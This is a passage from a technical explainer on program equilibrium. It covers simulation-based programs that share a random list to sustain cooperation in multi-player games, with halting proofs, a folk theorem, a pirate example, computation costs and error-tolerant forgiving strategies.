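All the schemes so far rely on the fact that a player who defects in a public goods game punishes everyone. A program that observes a defection doesn't need to determine whether that player defected unprovoked or was reacting to someone else. It defects in either case, which hurts whoever was responsible.

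Cooper and colleagues built a three-player game without this property. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish one of the others. Punishing player 2 transfers 3 from player 2 to player 3, and punishing player 3 does the reverse. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

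| | 2 and 3 cooperate | Only 2 defects | Only 3 defects | 2 and 3 defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 cooperates** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| **1 punishes 2** | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| **1 punishes 3** | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, since player 1's payoff never depends on player 1's own action. Player 2 would gain 5 by defecting alone. Player 3 can respond by defecting, and player 1 can respond by punishing player 2. Each response lowers player 2's payoff by 3, so neither is enough by itself to deter player 2, but both together leave player 2 with 5 instead of 6. The same holds for player 3.

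Cooperation by all three is therefore better than the minimax payoff for everyone, and programs that compare texts can sustain it. For programs that make one call, however, the two responses interfere with each other. To respond to player 2, player 3's program must simulate player 2 and defect if player 2 defects. But if player 1's program happens to simulate player 3, it then observes player 3 defecting, and that single action does not show whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2. If player 1 punishes player 3, player 2 is rewarded with a payoff of 3 for having defected first.

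Filan raised the same problem on AXRP. The other players should punish whoever first departs from the agreed outcome, but not a player who departs from it to punish someone else, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

### Why no way of choosing whom to simulate works

Cooper and colleagues prove that player 1 cannot get round this by simulating one player more often than the other, or by using a cleverer rule, as long as each program makes at most one call. Let a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities that player 1's program simulates player 2 and player 3, so a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1. Let s₂ be the probability that player 2's program simulates player 3, and s₃ the probability that player 3's program simulates player 2. Neither program needs to simulate player 1, who has nothing to gain by deviating. Both defect when they observe a defection.

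Suppose player 2 deviates and defects with probability q. Player 3 then defects with probability s₃q. Player 1's program observes player 2 defecting with probability a₂q and player 3 defecting with probability a₃s₃q.

Player 1 can respond to an observed defection in four ways: always punish player 2, always punish player 3, punish the player observed defecting, or punish the other one. Choosing at random between the two punishments doesn't help, because they cancel out. Always punishing player 2 fails because player 3 could then defect and collect an extra 3 whenever player 1 observes a defection. Always punishing player 3 fails in the same way, which leaves only the last two rules.

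Take first the rule of punishing the player observed defecting. For each defection, player 2 gains 5, loses 3s₃ to player 3's reaction, loses 3a₂ when player 1's program simulates player 2, and gets back 3a₃s₃ when it simulates player 3 and punishes the wrong player. Player 2 is deterred only if

3s₃ + 3a₂ − 3a₃s₃ ≥ 5.

Even if player 3 always reacted, so that s₃ were 1, this would require a₂ − a₃ ≥ 2/3, so player 1's program would have to simulate player 2 much more often than player 3. But the same calculation for a deviation by player 3 requires a₃ − a₂ ≥ 2/3. The two conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the two players can gain by defecting.

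Punishing the other player instead swaps the roles. Now player 1 punishes player 2 correctly when the simulation shows player 3 defecting in response, and rewards player 2 when it shows player 2's own defection. Player 2 is deterred only if

3s₃ + 3a₃s₃ − 3a₂ ≥ 5,

which requires a₃ − a₂ ≥ 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires a₂ − a₃ ≥ 2/3, and the two conditions conflict again.

The following table shows how the failure comes about. It gives each player's gain from defecting all the time when s₂ and s₃ are 1, the value most favourable to deterrence. Actual programs would need slightly lower values to halt.

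| Player 1's program simulates | Player 1 punishes | Player 2's gain | Player 3's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always player 2 | The player observed | −1 | 5 |
| Player 2 three times in four | The player observed | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Each half the time | The player observed | 2 | 2 |
| Each half the time | The other player | 2 | 2 |
| Always player 2 | The other player | 5 | −1 |

In the first row, player 2 is strongly deterred from defecting. But when player 3 defects, player 2 defects in response, and player 1's program, which observes only player 2, punishes the wrong player. Player 3 ends up with 11. Sharing the simulations equally makes the two kinds of punishment cancel, so only the loss of 3 from the other player's reaction offsets the gain of 5. The two players' gains add up to 4 in every row, and algebra shows that their sum is at least 4 under either rule, whatever the four probabilities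 are. Player 1 can therefore only shift the temptation from one player to the other, and one of them always gains at least 2 by defecting.

If players 2 and 3 ignored each other, the confusion would disappear, because any defection player 1's program observed would be an original one. But this would also halve the punishment, and player 1 can take only 3 from a defector, who gains 5 by defecting.

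The proof limits player 1 to a single simulation, but the programs in this particular game would halt without that limit. Players 2 and 3 never call player 1's program, so it could simulate both of them without starting a tree of simulations. Simulating each of them once is still not enough. If player 2 defects only occasionally, player 1's program observes player 2 defecting with probability q and player 3 with probability s₃q, so punishing the player observed lowers player 2's payoff by about 3(1 − s₃) per defection on balance. Player 3's reaction lowers it by another 3s₃, for a total of 3, still short of 5. Simulating each player many times could work, because a player who copies with probability below 1 defects somewhat less often than the player being copied, and enough simulations would reveal the difference. But this depends on the players agreeing in advance that nobody will simulate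 player 1. Cooper and colleagues give a more general solution, using programs that reconstruct several rounds of simulated history, in which the first defection comes before the reactions to it.

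## Programs that share a random sequence

A program has to run every player's program many times to reconstruct several rounds of play. If each program draws its own random numbers, the resulting tree of calls may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that every branch stops at the same point.

### How the program works

A program can ask for a random number whenever it needs one or, equivalently, receive an endless list of them at the start and read from it. Oesterheld told Filan that the second description is needed here. A program that receives its random numbers as an input can also choose which ones to pass on to the programs it simulates.

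Every submitted program receives the same list r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A trusted party might publish this list. Each program also has a private list, which it rarely uses. Player i's program works as follows.

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is the time step, T.
2. If T = 0, apply the policy π to an empty history and output the result.
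3. Otherwise, for every k from 1 to T, remove the first k numbers from the list and run all n programs, its own included, on the rest.
4. Put the resulting actions in order, starting with the runs that had the most numbers removed, and apply π to this history.

The count equals t with probability ε(1 − ε)^t, so it averages (1 − ε)/ε, like the length of a chain between two FairBots.

Suppose that three players all use ε = 0.1 and that the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T = 3. Each submitted program then reconstructs three rounds before it acts in a fourth:

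| Round | Numbers the programs receive | T in that round | History available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.57, … | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 1 | Round 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 2 | Rounds 1 and 2 |
| 4 (the real game) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 3 | Rounds 1 to 3 |

In round 1, all three programs immediately find a number below ε and act without simulating. In round 2, each program runs all three on the list that starts with 0.04, which reproduces round 1, and responds to what they did. In round 3, each reproduces rounds 1 and 2 and responds to both. The submitted programs reproduce rounds 1 to 3 and respond to them, and their output determines the payoffs. Many of these calls are exact repeats, so a program that stores results can skip most of them.

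The history solves the problem that programs with a single call could not. Suppose player 1 can punish only by moving payoff between players 2 and 3, and player 2's program defects whenever T is at least 1. Everyone cooperates in round 1, and only player 2 defects in round 2. In round 3, player 3 defects in response and player 1 punishes player 2. By round 4 the history contains defections by players 2 and 3, but player 2 defected a round earlier, so player 1 can keep punishing player 2.

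The program also runs itself, so the record includes its own earlier moves. The policy can therefore be any computable rule for a repeated game, including "repeat my last move if the opponent cooperated, and switch if not", which the FairBot could not implement.

### Why a simulated program cannot tell

Like a submitted program, a simulated program receives the other players' code and a list of random numbers. Its caller has removed some numbers from the front of the list, but the remaining numbers are still independent and random, and nothing in the list shows how many are missing. In the example, a program that receives 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 might be running inside a simulation in round 3, or it might be the submitted program in a game whose list began with 0.35.

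A program can count the rounds that came before but has no information about how many come after. A player in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round is in the same position, since the player can't tell whether the current round is the last. As in the two-player case, a program therefore cannot defect only in the real game. At ε = 0.1, any given round has a 90% chance of being a simulation.

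Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that lets two agents watch a simulation of their encounter before they play the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated agents have no such device, an agent that has watched a simulation can conclude that it is in the real game, where defection has no later consequences, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. But if the simulated agents also have the device, and it fails to run with a small probability such as 1%, any agent may be inside a simulation that others are watching, and cooperation becomes possible. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device. Each program reconstructs the same sequence of encounters for itself from the same random numbers, without a central machine to stage them.

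### Why the programs halt

The players don't need to agree on ε for the programs to halt. Suppose that three programs use 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and receive the same list as before. The first two count three numbers before the stopping point. The third stops at 0.35, so its count is 1. We can show that every call ends by using the smallest ε, 0.1, to count the numbers before the stopping point in every list that a program receives. The original list has a count of 3. Each call removes at least one number but none beyond the program's own stopping point, which can't be later than the one for 0.1. The count therefore falls with each level of simulation until it reaches zero. The list then begins with a number below 0.1, which is below every program's ε, so every program acts immediately.

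The count is finite with probability 1 as long as every ε is above zero, which proves that the programs halt for any number of players. (The proof assumes that comparing a number with ε takes no time and that the policies are computable.)

A player who wants to deviate may submit something quite different, though, and the equilibrium argument has to cover those programs as well. Cooper and colleagues prove that halting survives one outsider among programs of their kind if the outsider's program meets certain conditions. They concern calls in which it runs one of the submitted programs against the actual line-up of opponents:

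- It never runs itself in this way.
- When it runs another player's program, it passes on the shared list with at most c numbers removed, where c is some fixed number. It may remove none.
- It makes only finitely many such calls directly, and it halts if they all halt.

A further technical condition forbids passing on freak lists that chance would produce with probability zero.

These conditions allow the outsider, for example, to run the next player's program on exactly the list it received and copy the result. This program has no stopping rule of its own, but the calls still end because every second call goes to a program that shortens the list. The theorem allows only one outsider because two such programs that ran each other would pass the same list back and forth forever.

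Removing too many numbers is a subtler danger. If the list begins 0.04, 0.57, 0.91 and the outsider removes two numbers, it skips the stopping point, and the next program starts a new count from 0.91. The proof therefore relies on a later run of c + 1 consecutive numbers that are all below the others' smallest ε. Such a run appears with probability 1, and the outsider cannot skip it. This guarantees that the programs halt, but not that they halt soon. With c = 2 and ε = 0.1, the first such run takes about 1,110 draws on average.

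### Hiding actions that depend on private numbers

The shared list makes behaviour predictable, so a deviator might prefer to use the private one. Cooper and colleagues make that use detectable. When one of their programs simulates another, the call normally returns an action. If the simulated program reads any of its private numbers, the call instead returns a special symbol, which shows that the program used private randomness but hides its action. Passing the private list to another program does not count as reading it.

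The test checks whether a program reads the private numbers, because reading a location in memory is easy to detect. What matters is whether the program's action depends on those numbers, but no general procedure can determine this from its code.

Hiding the simulated programs' actions prevents correlations that the real programs' actions don't have. These correlations would arise if the caller supplied private numbers of its own and observed what the simulated programs did with them, because several programs would then be using the same supposedly private numbers. Hiding the actions also means that no simulated result depends on anyone's private numbers. All the submitted programs therefore reconstruct exactly the same history, even after a player has randomised privately, and they can then forgive that player if their policies allow it.

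Policies can treat the symbol as an offence. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of twenty resources and a thief who picks one at random. If the others can stop the thief only by waiting at the right resource, they can't stop one who chooses with private numbers, so they may have to punish private choice itself. Filan objected that this rule would be hard to coordinate on, because people may reasonably feel their private randomness is their own business. Oesterheld thought this was a fair point and suggested that some games could allow private choices where they do no harm, such as choosing a password, which everyone could work out if the program had to choose it with the shared numbers.

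Programs that punish may also need private random numbers. If guards used the shared list to decide which resource to watch, the thief's program could use the same list to avoid them. Privately randomised punishment therefore also appears in later records as a hidden action, but the other programs can distinguish it from a new offence because the history shows that an offence came first.

### The repeated game and its folk theorem

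Suppose that all the programs, except possibly one, are of this kind and use a common ε. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected payoffs then satisfy

payoff in the program game = ε × total payoff in the repeated game,

where the repeated game continues after each round with probability 1 − ε. In this repeated game, all players observe a common random number in each round, and each may hide an action from the others. The remaining program can be anything that halts against the rest. Whatever it does when T = t, given the history, serves as its strategy in round t + 1.

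The factor ε arises because the repeated game counts the payoffs from every round, while the program game counts only those from the last. The repeated game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)^(t − 1), and round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). Expected payoffs in the program game are therefore ε times those in the repeated game. Multiplying payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change which strategy is best, so an equilibrium of the repeated game becomes an equilibrium among programs.

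Repeated games have a great many equilibria, and Cooper and colleagues show the same for their programs in a folk theorem. For some small enough common ε, the programs can sustain any given set of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that the players could produce it with correlated randomisation and that it gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

The proof starts with a fixed plan that specifies everyone's action in each round and yields the desired payoffs on average. The plan has to spread each player's good and bad rounds evenly. If player 1 made all the sacrifices first, player 2 would have little left to gain by the time player 1 was supposed to be rewarded, and would defect. A known lemma about repeated games gives a plan that keeps each player's expected future payoffs close to the target at every round. All the programs follow the plan until someone departs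 from it. From then on, the others hold the first player who departed to the minimax payoff.

Departing from the plan gains a player at most some amount G in one round, and costs that player at least L per round on average from then on. After any given round, the game lasts another (1 − ε)/ε rounds on average. Departing does not pay if

G ≤ L(1 − ε)/ε, or equivalently ε ≤ L/(G + L).

Since L is above zero, a small enough ε always satisfies this. The payoff must be strictly above the minimax payoff, because a player who received only the minimax payoff would have nothing to lose. Tennenholtz's theorem allows equality because programs that compare texts detect a different program immediately, whereas a program that simulates has a chance ε of acting before it has examined anything.

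The bound is easy to apply to the earlier games if the policy is to cooperate until someone defects and punish from then on. In the two-player dilemma, a defector gains 1 once and then gets 1 instead of 3, so ε can be at most 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, the same as for two FairBots. In the game where player 1 moves payoff between the other two, a defector gains 5 once and then gets 5 instead of 6, so ε can be at most 1/6.

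Large groups benefit more. In the linear public goods game, G is 1 − r/n and L is r − 1, which gives

ε ≤ n(r − 1)/(r(n − 1)).

At r = 3, the limit is 0.74 for ten players and 0.67 for a thousand, compared with only 0.24 and 0.002 under random copying. Here, one defection in the record makes every other player stop contributing, however large the group. The simulations are shallower, but each step back still requires running all n programs.

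### Three pirates and a lawyer

The construction is most useful when punishment requires several players to act at once. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with the gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. At most two pirates can get away with the gold, and if all three defect, the two with the lowest numbers succeed.

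| What the pirates do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires the lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for the others |
| Two or three hire the lawyer | 9 each, whatever the third does |
| One defects, and at most one hires the lawyer | 14 for the defector, 0 for the others |
| Two defect | 14 for each defector, 0 for the third |
| All defect | 14 for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |

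Without programs, cooperation by all three pirates is unstable, since any one of them can get 14 by defecting. One pirate can't hire a lawyer against the defector alone, because a pirate who has just lost the gold can't pay the fee. The other two have to hire the lawyer together, and then the defector gets 9.

Every pirate submits a program that cooperates if everyone cooperated in every round of the history, and otherwise hires the lawyer. When only these three programs play, they always cooperate and each pirate gets 10.

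Suppose that one pirate submits some other program. Let X be the first round in which it does something other than cooperate or reads its private numbers. The real game is round T + 1, so there are three cases.

- If X is later than T + 1, everyone cooperates and the deviator gets 10.
- If X equals T + 1, the deviation happens for the first time in the real game. The other two have a clean record in front of them and cooperate, so the deviator gets at most 14.
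- If X is earlier than T + 1, the deviation is on record. Both of the others hire the lawyer and the deviator gets 9.

The deviator's expected gain is therefore at most

4 · P(X = T + 1) − P(X < T + 1).

These two probabilities are linked, because the program behaves in the same way in round t whether or not round t is the real game. For any t, the real game falls in a later round (1 − ε)/ε times as often as it falls in round t itself. Summing over all rounds gives

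P(X < T + 1) = ((1 − ε)/ε) · P(X = T + 1),

so the gain is at most (4 − (1 − ε)/ε) · P(X = T + 1). This is zero or negative exactly when ε ≤ 1/5, in agreement with L/(G + L) for a gain of 4 and a loss of 1.

The simplest deviation is to defect in every round, which yields 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise:

| ε | Average T | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 9.05 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
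| 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11.5 |

A program does not benefit from choosing carefully when to defect. At ε = 0.1, a program that defects only when T is exactly 7 gains 4 about 5% of the time and loses 1 about 43% of the time. Defecting rarely and at random does not help either. If a program uses private random numbers to defect once in a hundred games, every simulation of it returns the special symbol. The others hire the lawyer whenever T is at least 1, and the deviator gets about 9.1.

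All this relies on the two other pirates having the same record. Since they use the same list and the same ε, either both look back and find the deviation or neither does, so one never hires the lawyer while the other still cooperates.

### What the theorem leaves open

Both the correspondence with repeated games and the folk theorem assume that every program uses the same ε. Filan found it sad that the good properties might depend on everyone adopting the same scheme, and Oesterheld agreed that this is a drawback compared with the original two-player programs. If the values differ, the programs still halt, but he found it hard to think of a repeated game in which every player has a separate chance of stopping. The problem is clearest for plans that vary from round to round, such as taking turns, because programs that count different numbers of rounds can disagree about whose turn it is.

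Some games work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. The pirates can use different values of ε as long as none is above 1/5. Of the two pirates facing a deviator, the one with the larger ε looks back less far, and every round in this pirate's record is also in the other's. If the pirate with the shorter record finds a deviation, so does the other, and both hire the lawyer. The calculation above therefore holds with the larger ε.

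The theorem also leaves payoffs undefined for programs that never halt. An actual contest would need a rule for them, and the wrong rule can destroy the equilibrium. If a program that never halts counts as having defected, pirate 1 could submit a program that loops forever on any input. When T = 0, the other two cooperate and pirate 1 gets 14. When T is larger, their programs get stuck simulating pirate 1's, so all three count as defecting, and pirate 1 gets 14 again. A rule that counted the stuck programs as having hired the lawyer would give pirate 1 only 9, though which rule is safe depends on the game.

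Finally, the theorem admits bad outcomes as readily as good ones. Pirates 1 and 2 each have a minimax payoff of 9, because either can always secure a place among the first two defectors unless the others hire the lawyer. Pirate 3's is 0, because the other two can both defect. Any feasible payoffs above those levels are possible, and the condition ε ≤ L/(G + L) shows how small ε must be. Three examples:

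| Plan | Payoffs of pirates 1, 2 and 3 | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate in every round | 10, 10, 10 | 1/5 |
| The shared numbers choose two pirates to take the gold, with equal chances for each pair | 9.33, 9.33, 9.33 | 1/43 |
| Pirates 1 and 2 take the gold in 99% of rounds, and all cooperate in the rest | 13.96, 13.96, 0.10 | 1/41 |

The second plan is worse for everyone than cooperation, and the third leaves pirate 3 with almost nothing. Yet no pirate gains by replacing only their own program. In the setting with a shared simulation device, Kovarik and colleagues point out that an agent can also use the threat of permanent punishment for extortion. For example, one agent might demand that the other let it defect whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

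Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often regard folk theorems as good news, but he has "very mixed feelings" about them because many of the equilibria are very bad for some player. Filan added that having more equilibria makes players less likely to settle on the same one. If one pirate's author aims for the first plan and another's for the third, each program will record the other's moves as deviations and start punishing. Permanent punishment makes such a mismatch more harmful. Cooper and colleagues note that programs could instead punish only until the deviator is worse off than without the deviation, counting any hidden actions in the way least favourable to the deviator. Oesterheld also thought the shape of the set of equilibria helps somewhat. With shared randomness, any mixture of two outcomes in the set is also in the set, so players who want different outcomes can aim for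 a compromise.

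## Ten programs: running cost and the spread of errors

The shared list guarantees that every simulation ends, but the number of simulations can still be very large. Cooper and colleagues show how fast this number grows and how storing results keeps it small. Their theorems assume that every simulation returns the right action. In practice, a simulation may occasionally return the wrong one, and in a group of ten a single error can end cooperation.

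### Counting the calls

Suppose ten programs receive the same random list and use the same ε. A program at time step T simulates the T previous rounds. At T = 1, it runs all ten programs once, which takes 10 calls. At T = 2, it runs all ten at time step 0, where they act immediately, and all ten at time step 1, where each makes 10 more calls, for a total of 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 calls.

In general, a program at time step T makes all the calls it would make at T − 1 and also runs n programs at time step T − 1, each with a call tree of that same size. Counting the program itself, every extra step multiplies the tree by n + 1, so the number of calls is

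(n + 1)^T − 1.

Nearly all of these calls are repeats, because a game has only n different programs to run in each of T rounds, or nT distinct calls.

| T | Calls made by one of ten programs | Distinct calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,330 | 30 |
| 5 | 161,050 | 50 |
| 10 | about 26 billion | 100 |

If each call took one second, the distinct calls at T = 5 would take 50 seconds and the full tree about 45 hours. T = 5 is a short record, because at ε = 0.05 the average T is 19 and just over half of all games have a T of 13 or more.

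The average number of calls is infinite for almost any useful ε. Each step makes the tree eleven times larger, and the chance of going one step further is 1 − ε, so the average is finite only if 11(1 − ε) is below 1, that is, if ε is above 10/11. Cooper and colleagues prove a version in which programs can have different values of ε. If at least two programs have an ε below 1/2, every program that ever simulates has an infinite expected running time. Their proof follows only two calls at each step, in which a program runs itself and another program with ε below 1/2. These two calls double the tree, and the chance of another step is more than 1/2.

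### Storing results

The remedy is memoization, which means storing the result of each call and looking it up when the same call occurs again. The average number of distinct calls is n times the average T, or

n(1 − ε)/ε,

which is 190 for ten programs at ε = 0.05. Cooper and colleagues prove that with memoization the expected running time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the policies themselves run in polynomial time. More exactly, if a policy needs time proportional to (t + 1)^k for a record of t rounds, the expected total grows no faster than (1/ε)^(k + 1) as ε shrinks. For a policy that reads the whole record each time, k is 1. Halving a small ε then roughly doubles the number of calls but can quadruple the running time.

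Memoization works only if a repeated call would have returned the same result, so a program's output must depend only on its code, its inputs and its random numbers. A program that checked the time of day or consulted a changing website would violate this requirement. Private random numbers do not cause a problem, because a simulated program that reads them returns the special symbol instead of its action, whatever the numbers are.

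The store must also cover calls made inside simulated programs. A submitted program's direct calls are all different, so storing only those would save nothing. Calls repeat when the programs it simulates reconstruct the same early rounds. The algorithm works forwards from round 1, so when a simulated program needs an earlier round, that round's result is already in the store.

Storage takes little space, since each entry is a single action. At ε = 0.05, ten programs need 1,000 entries or more in only 0.6% of games. If all ten keep separate stores, they make an average of 1,900 calls in total. A shared store would reduce this to 190, but the players would have to trust whoever ran it.

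### Skipping the calls

Memoization removes repeated computation, but the programs still reconstruct every round. In the interview, Filan pointed out that programs which cooperate by finding proofs about each other avoid this, since they need only enough time to find the proof. Oesterheld responded with the compiler that could eliminate the calls two FairBots make. It would look for a few specific patterns, much as ordinary compilers do, rather than search for proofs in general.

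The same shortcut could work for ten programs. If a compiler recognises all of them and every policy contributes after a clean record, then all ten contribute in round 1, which keeps the record clean for round 2, and so on. The program can therefore contribute without making any calls. If one of the ten is unfamiliar, the compiler can work out the other nine actions from their policies and run only the unfamiliar one, once per round. At ε = 0.05, that takes 19 calls on average instead of 190. This saves the most time when each call is slow, as with large neural networks, but those are also the hardest programs for a compiler to recognise.

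### When one result in a hundred is wrong

The published theorems on simulating programs do not cover accidental errors, so the figures in the rest of this section are calculations based on the following assumptions. All the programs are trying to cooperate in the linear public goods game. Each distinct call, and each submitted program, wrongly produces "keep" with probability δ = 0.01, independently of the others. The opposite mistake never happens. The programs use stored results, so a wrong result is the same in every program's record.

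Consider first the schemes in which each program simulates only one other and copies it. Let x be the probability that a program keeps. It keeps if it makes an error itself, or if it makes no error, simulates another program and observes that program keeping. So

x = δ + (1 − δ)(1 − ε)x,

which gives

x = δ/(1 − (1 − δ)(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.05, a 1% error rate produces a defection rate of about 17%, because the average chain has 19 calls and each program passes on any error made further down the chain. The number of players does not appear in the formula because group size does not affect the length of a chain.

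Programs with the shared list examine everyone, so they are exposed to more errors. Suppose they never forgive, so that each contributes only if the whole record is clean. A record of T rounds contains nT actions and is free of errors with probability (1 − δ)^(nT). Averaging over T gives

chance of a clean record = ε/(1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)^n).

At ε = 0.05 this is about 64% for three programs and 36% for ten. The 190 distinct calls made by ten programs contain 1.9 errors on average, and a single error is enough to end cooperation.

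| ε | Defection rate when each copies one other | Clean record, 3 programs | Clean record, 10 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 64% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 89% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 97% | 91% |

Memoization limits errors as well as running time. Without stored results, each repeat of a call could go wrong separately, and with an unforgiving policy any error in the tree spreads all the way up. At T = 2, a program's 120 calls would all be correct only 30% of the time. Over all values of T, ten programs at ε = 0.05 would have a clean record in about 11% of games instead of 36%.

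### A small ε deters defection but collects errors

In every scheme so far, a small ε made punishment more certain, and its only drawback was longer computing time. Errors add a second drawback, because a smaller ε produces a longer record, which contains more errors. The safest choice is usually the largest ε that still deters defection.

Errors also weaken deterrence itself. Under an unforgiving policy, a mistake ends cooperation just as surely as a deliberate defection. A player who is considering whether to defect therefore has less future cooperation to lose. In the condition for equilibrium, the chance that cooperation ends after a given round, either because the game stops or because somebody has made a mistake, takes the place of ε:

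1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)^n ≤ L/(G + L).

With ten players and r = 3, the one-round gain from defecting, G, is 0.7, and the loss per round afterwards, L, is 2. The largest permitted ε falls from 0.74 to 0.71, and at 0.71 the record is clean 96% of the time.

When cooperation brings smaller gains, the range of usable ε is much narrower. At r = 1.1, ten error-free programs could use any ε up to 0.10. With 1% errors the limit drops to 0.006, and at that value the record is clean in only 6% of games. With eleven programs no ε works, because somebody makes a mistake in 10.5% of rounds and deterrence requires cooperation to end after at most 10% of them.

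With random copying, errors hardly change how defections spread from program to program, so for ten players at r = 3 they lower the upper limit on ε only from 0.241 to 0.233. But the limit shrinks as the group grows, and the defection rate at the limit rises. For a hundred players, ε can be at most about 0.011, and nearly half of all actions are defections at that limit. With an error rate of 1%, no value of ε works for more than 201 players.

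### Repairing a mistake

Oesterheld told Filan that game theory gives no clear answer about how severe a policy should be, even in simple cases such as an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time. But research on repeated games has produced rules that recover from mistakes without inviting exploitation.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, construct a strategy for any number of players. It has five rules:

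- Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
- Accept punishment after defecting more often than the others, by cooperating while they defect.
- Punish players who have defected more often.
- Return to cooperation after a long breakdown if all players but one have just cooperated.
- Defect in all other cases.

The strategy counts defections. In a linear public goods game, players who have defected equally often over some period have also earned the same total, regardless of the order in which they defected. Suppose one of ten players defects by mistake. In the next round, that player contributes and the other nine defect. After these two rounds, all ten have defected once, so they all contribute again.

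Murase and Baek prove that if everyone uses this strategy, the players cooperate almost all the time as the error rate approaches zero, and that no opponent can earn more than a player who uses it. In their simulations, with an error rate of one in 10,000, all players cooperated in 99.9% of rounds with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four.

These results are for games with no chance of stopping after each round, but the basic repair also works in the program game. At n = 10 and r = 3, a player who defects once gains 0.7. In the next round this player gets 0.3 instead of 3, a loss of 2.7. If there are no other errors, defecting brings no net gain as long as 0.7 ≤ 2.7(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 0.74, which is the same limit as for permanent punishment. One round is enough because the player who defected has to contribute while everyone else keeps.

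At ε = 0.05, a mistake now matters only if the real game falls in the round when the programs are repairing it, which happens about 8% of the time. The programs contribute about 92% of the time, compared with 35% under permanent punishment. At r = 1.1, ten programs that repair mistakes can use an ε of up to 0.09 and still contribute about 92% of the time. Ten unforgiving programs cooperated in about 6% of games at that r, and eleven could not cooperate at all.

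The next table compares the three policies at r = 3, with a 1% error rate and, for each policy, the largest ε that still deters defection. The calculation for the last policy ignores further errors during a repair.

| Programs | Random copying | Never forgive | Repair in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% contribute (ε = 0.23) | 95% (ε = 0.71) | 97% (ε = 0.72) |
| 50 | 76% (ε = 0.03) | 69% (ε = 0.47) | 85% (ε = 0.57) |
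| 100 | 51% (ε = 0.01) | 16% (ε = 0.11) | 73% (ε = 0.43) |

The choice among the three policies makes little difference with ten programs and a well-chosen ε, but a large one with a hundred, where never forgiving is the worst policy.

### What makes repair easier for programs

Murase and Baek describe two difficulties that are less serious for programs, the first of which is memory. They show that a strategy with these properties must remember at least n rounds, and theirs remembers 2n − 1, or 19 for ten players. With a shorter memory, a player may not be able to tell whether someone who defects is correcting an earlier error or attacking the group. If the last round of full cooperation drops out of memory, the players can get stuck defecting until n − 1 of them cooperate by mistake in the same round, which for ten players and 1% errors would take far longer than any game lasts. A program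 with the shared list reconstructs the whole record from round 1, so it can always tell who defected first.

The second is disagreement about what happened. If each program makes its own mistakes when it runs the others, their records differ. At ε = 0.05, all ten records are free of errors in only about 8% of games. Players in an ordinary repeated game would have to reconcile their different memories before they could cooperate again. Murase and Baek expect their strategy to do this eventually, but through full defection and a very unlikely set of errors. The programs don't have to reconcile their records, because only one round is real. Each record includes the recovery from its own errors, so in the public goods game each program still contributes about 92% of the time. Disagreement would do more damage in a game such as the pirates', where two players have to punish together.

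Punishment must also last longer in that game before the programs can forgive. A pirate gains 4 by defecting and loses 1 each round the others hire the lawyer, so even with no errors, the punishment must last at least five rounds at ε = 0.05. At ε = 1/5, the highest value that permits cooperation, it must be permanent.

Murase and Baek also discuss simpler rules, the "all-or-none" strategies, in which a player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did. After one mistake, all the players keep for k rounds and then cooperate again. The punishment is milder because the player who made the mistake keeps too. At r = 3, one round of punishment is still enough for ten players if ε is at most 0.65. At r = 1.1, a defector gains 0.89 and loses only 0.1 per round of punishment, so the punishment must last at least nine rounds.

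### Why larger groups need more information

Another way to forgive is to overlook small numbers of defections. Ten programs could stop contributing for good only after a round in which at least two players kept. A single mistake would then have no consequences, and two or more mistakes occur together in only about 0.4% of rounds. A deliberate defector would usually go unpunished too, but would trigger the punishment if another player made a mistake in the same round, which happens about 9% of the time. At r = 3, this is enough to deter defection if ε is at most 0.19. The programs then contribute 97% of the time, as they do when they repair mistakes, but the record is longer, with about 43 distinct calls on average instead of 4.

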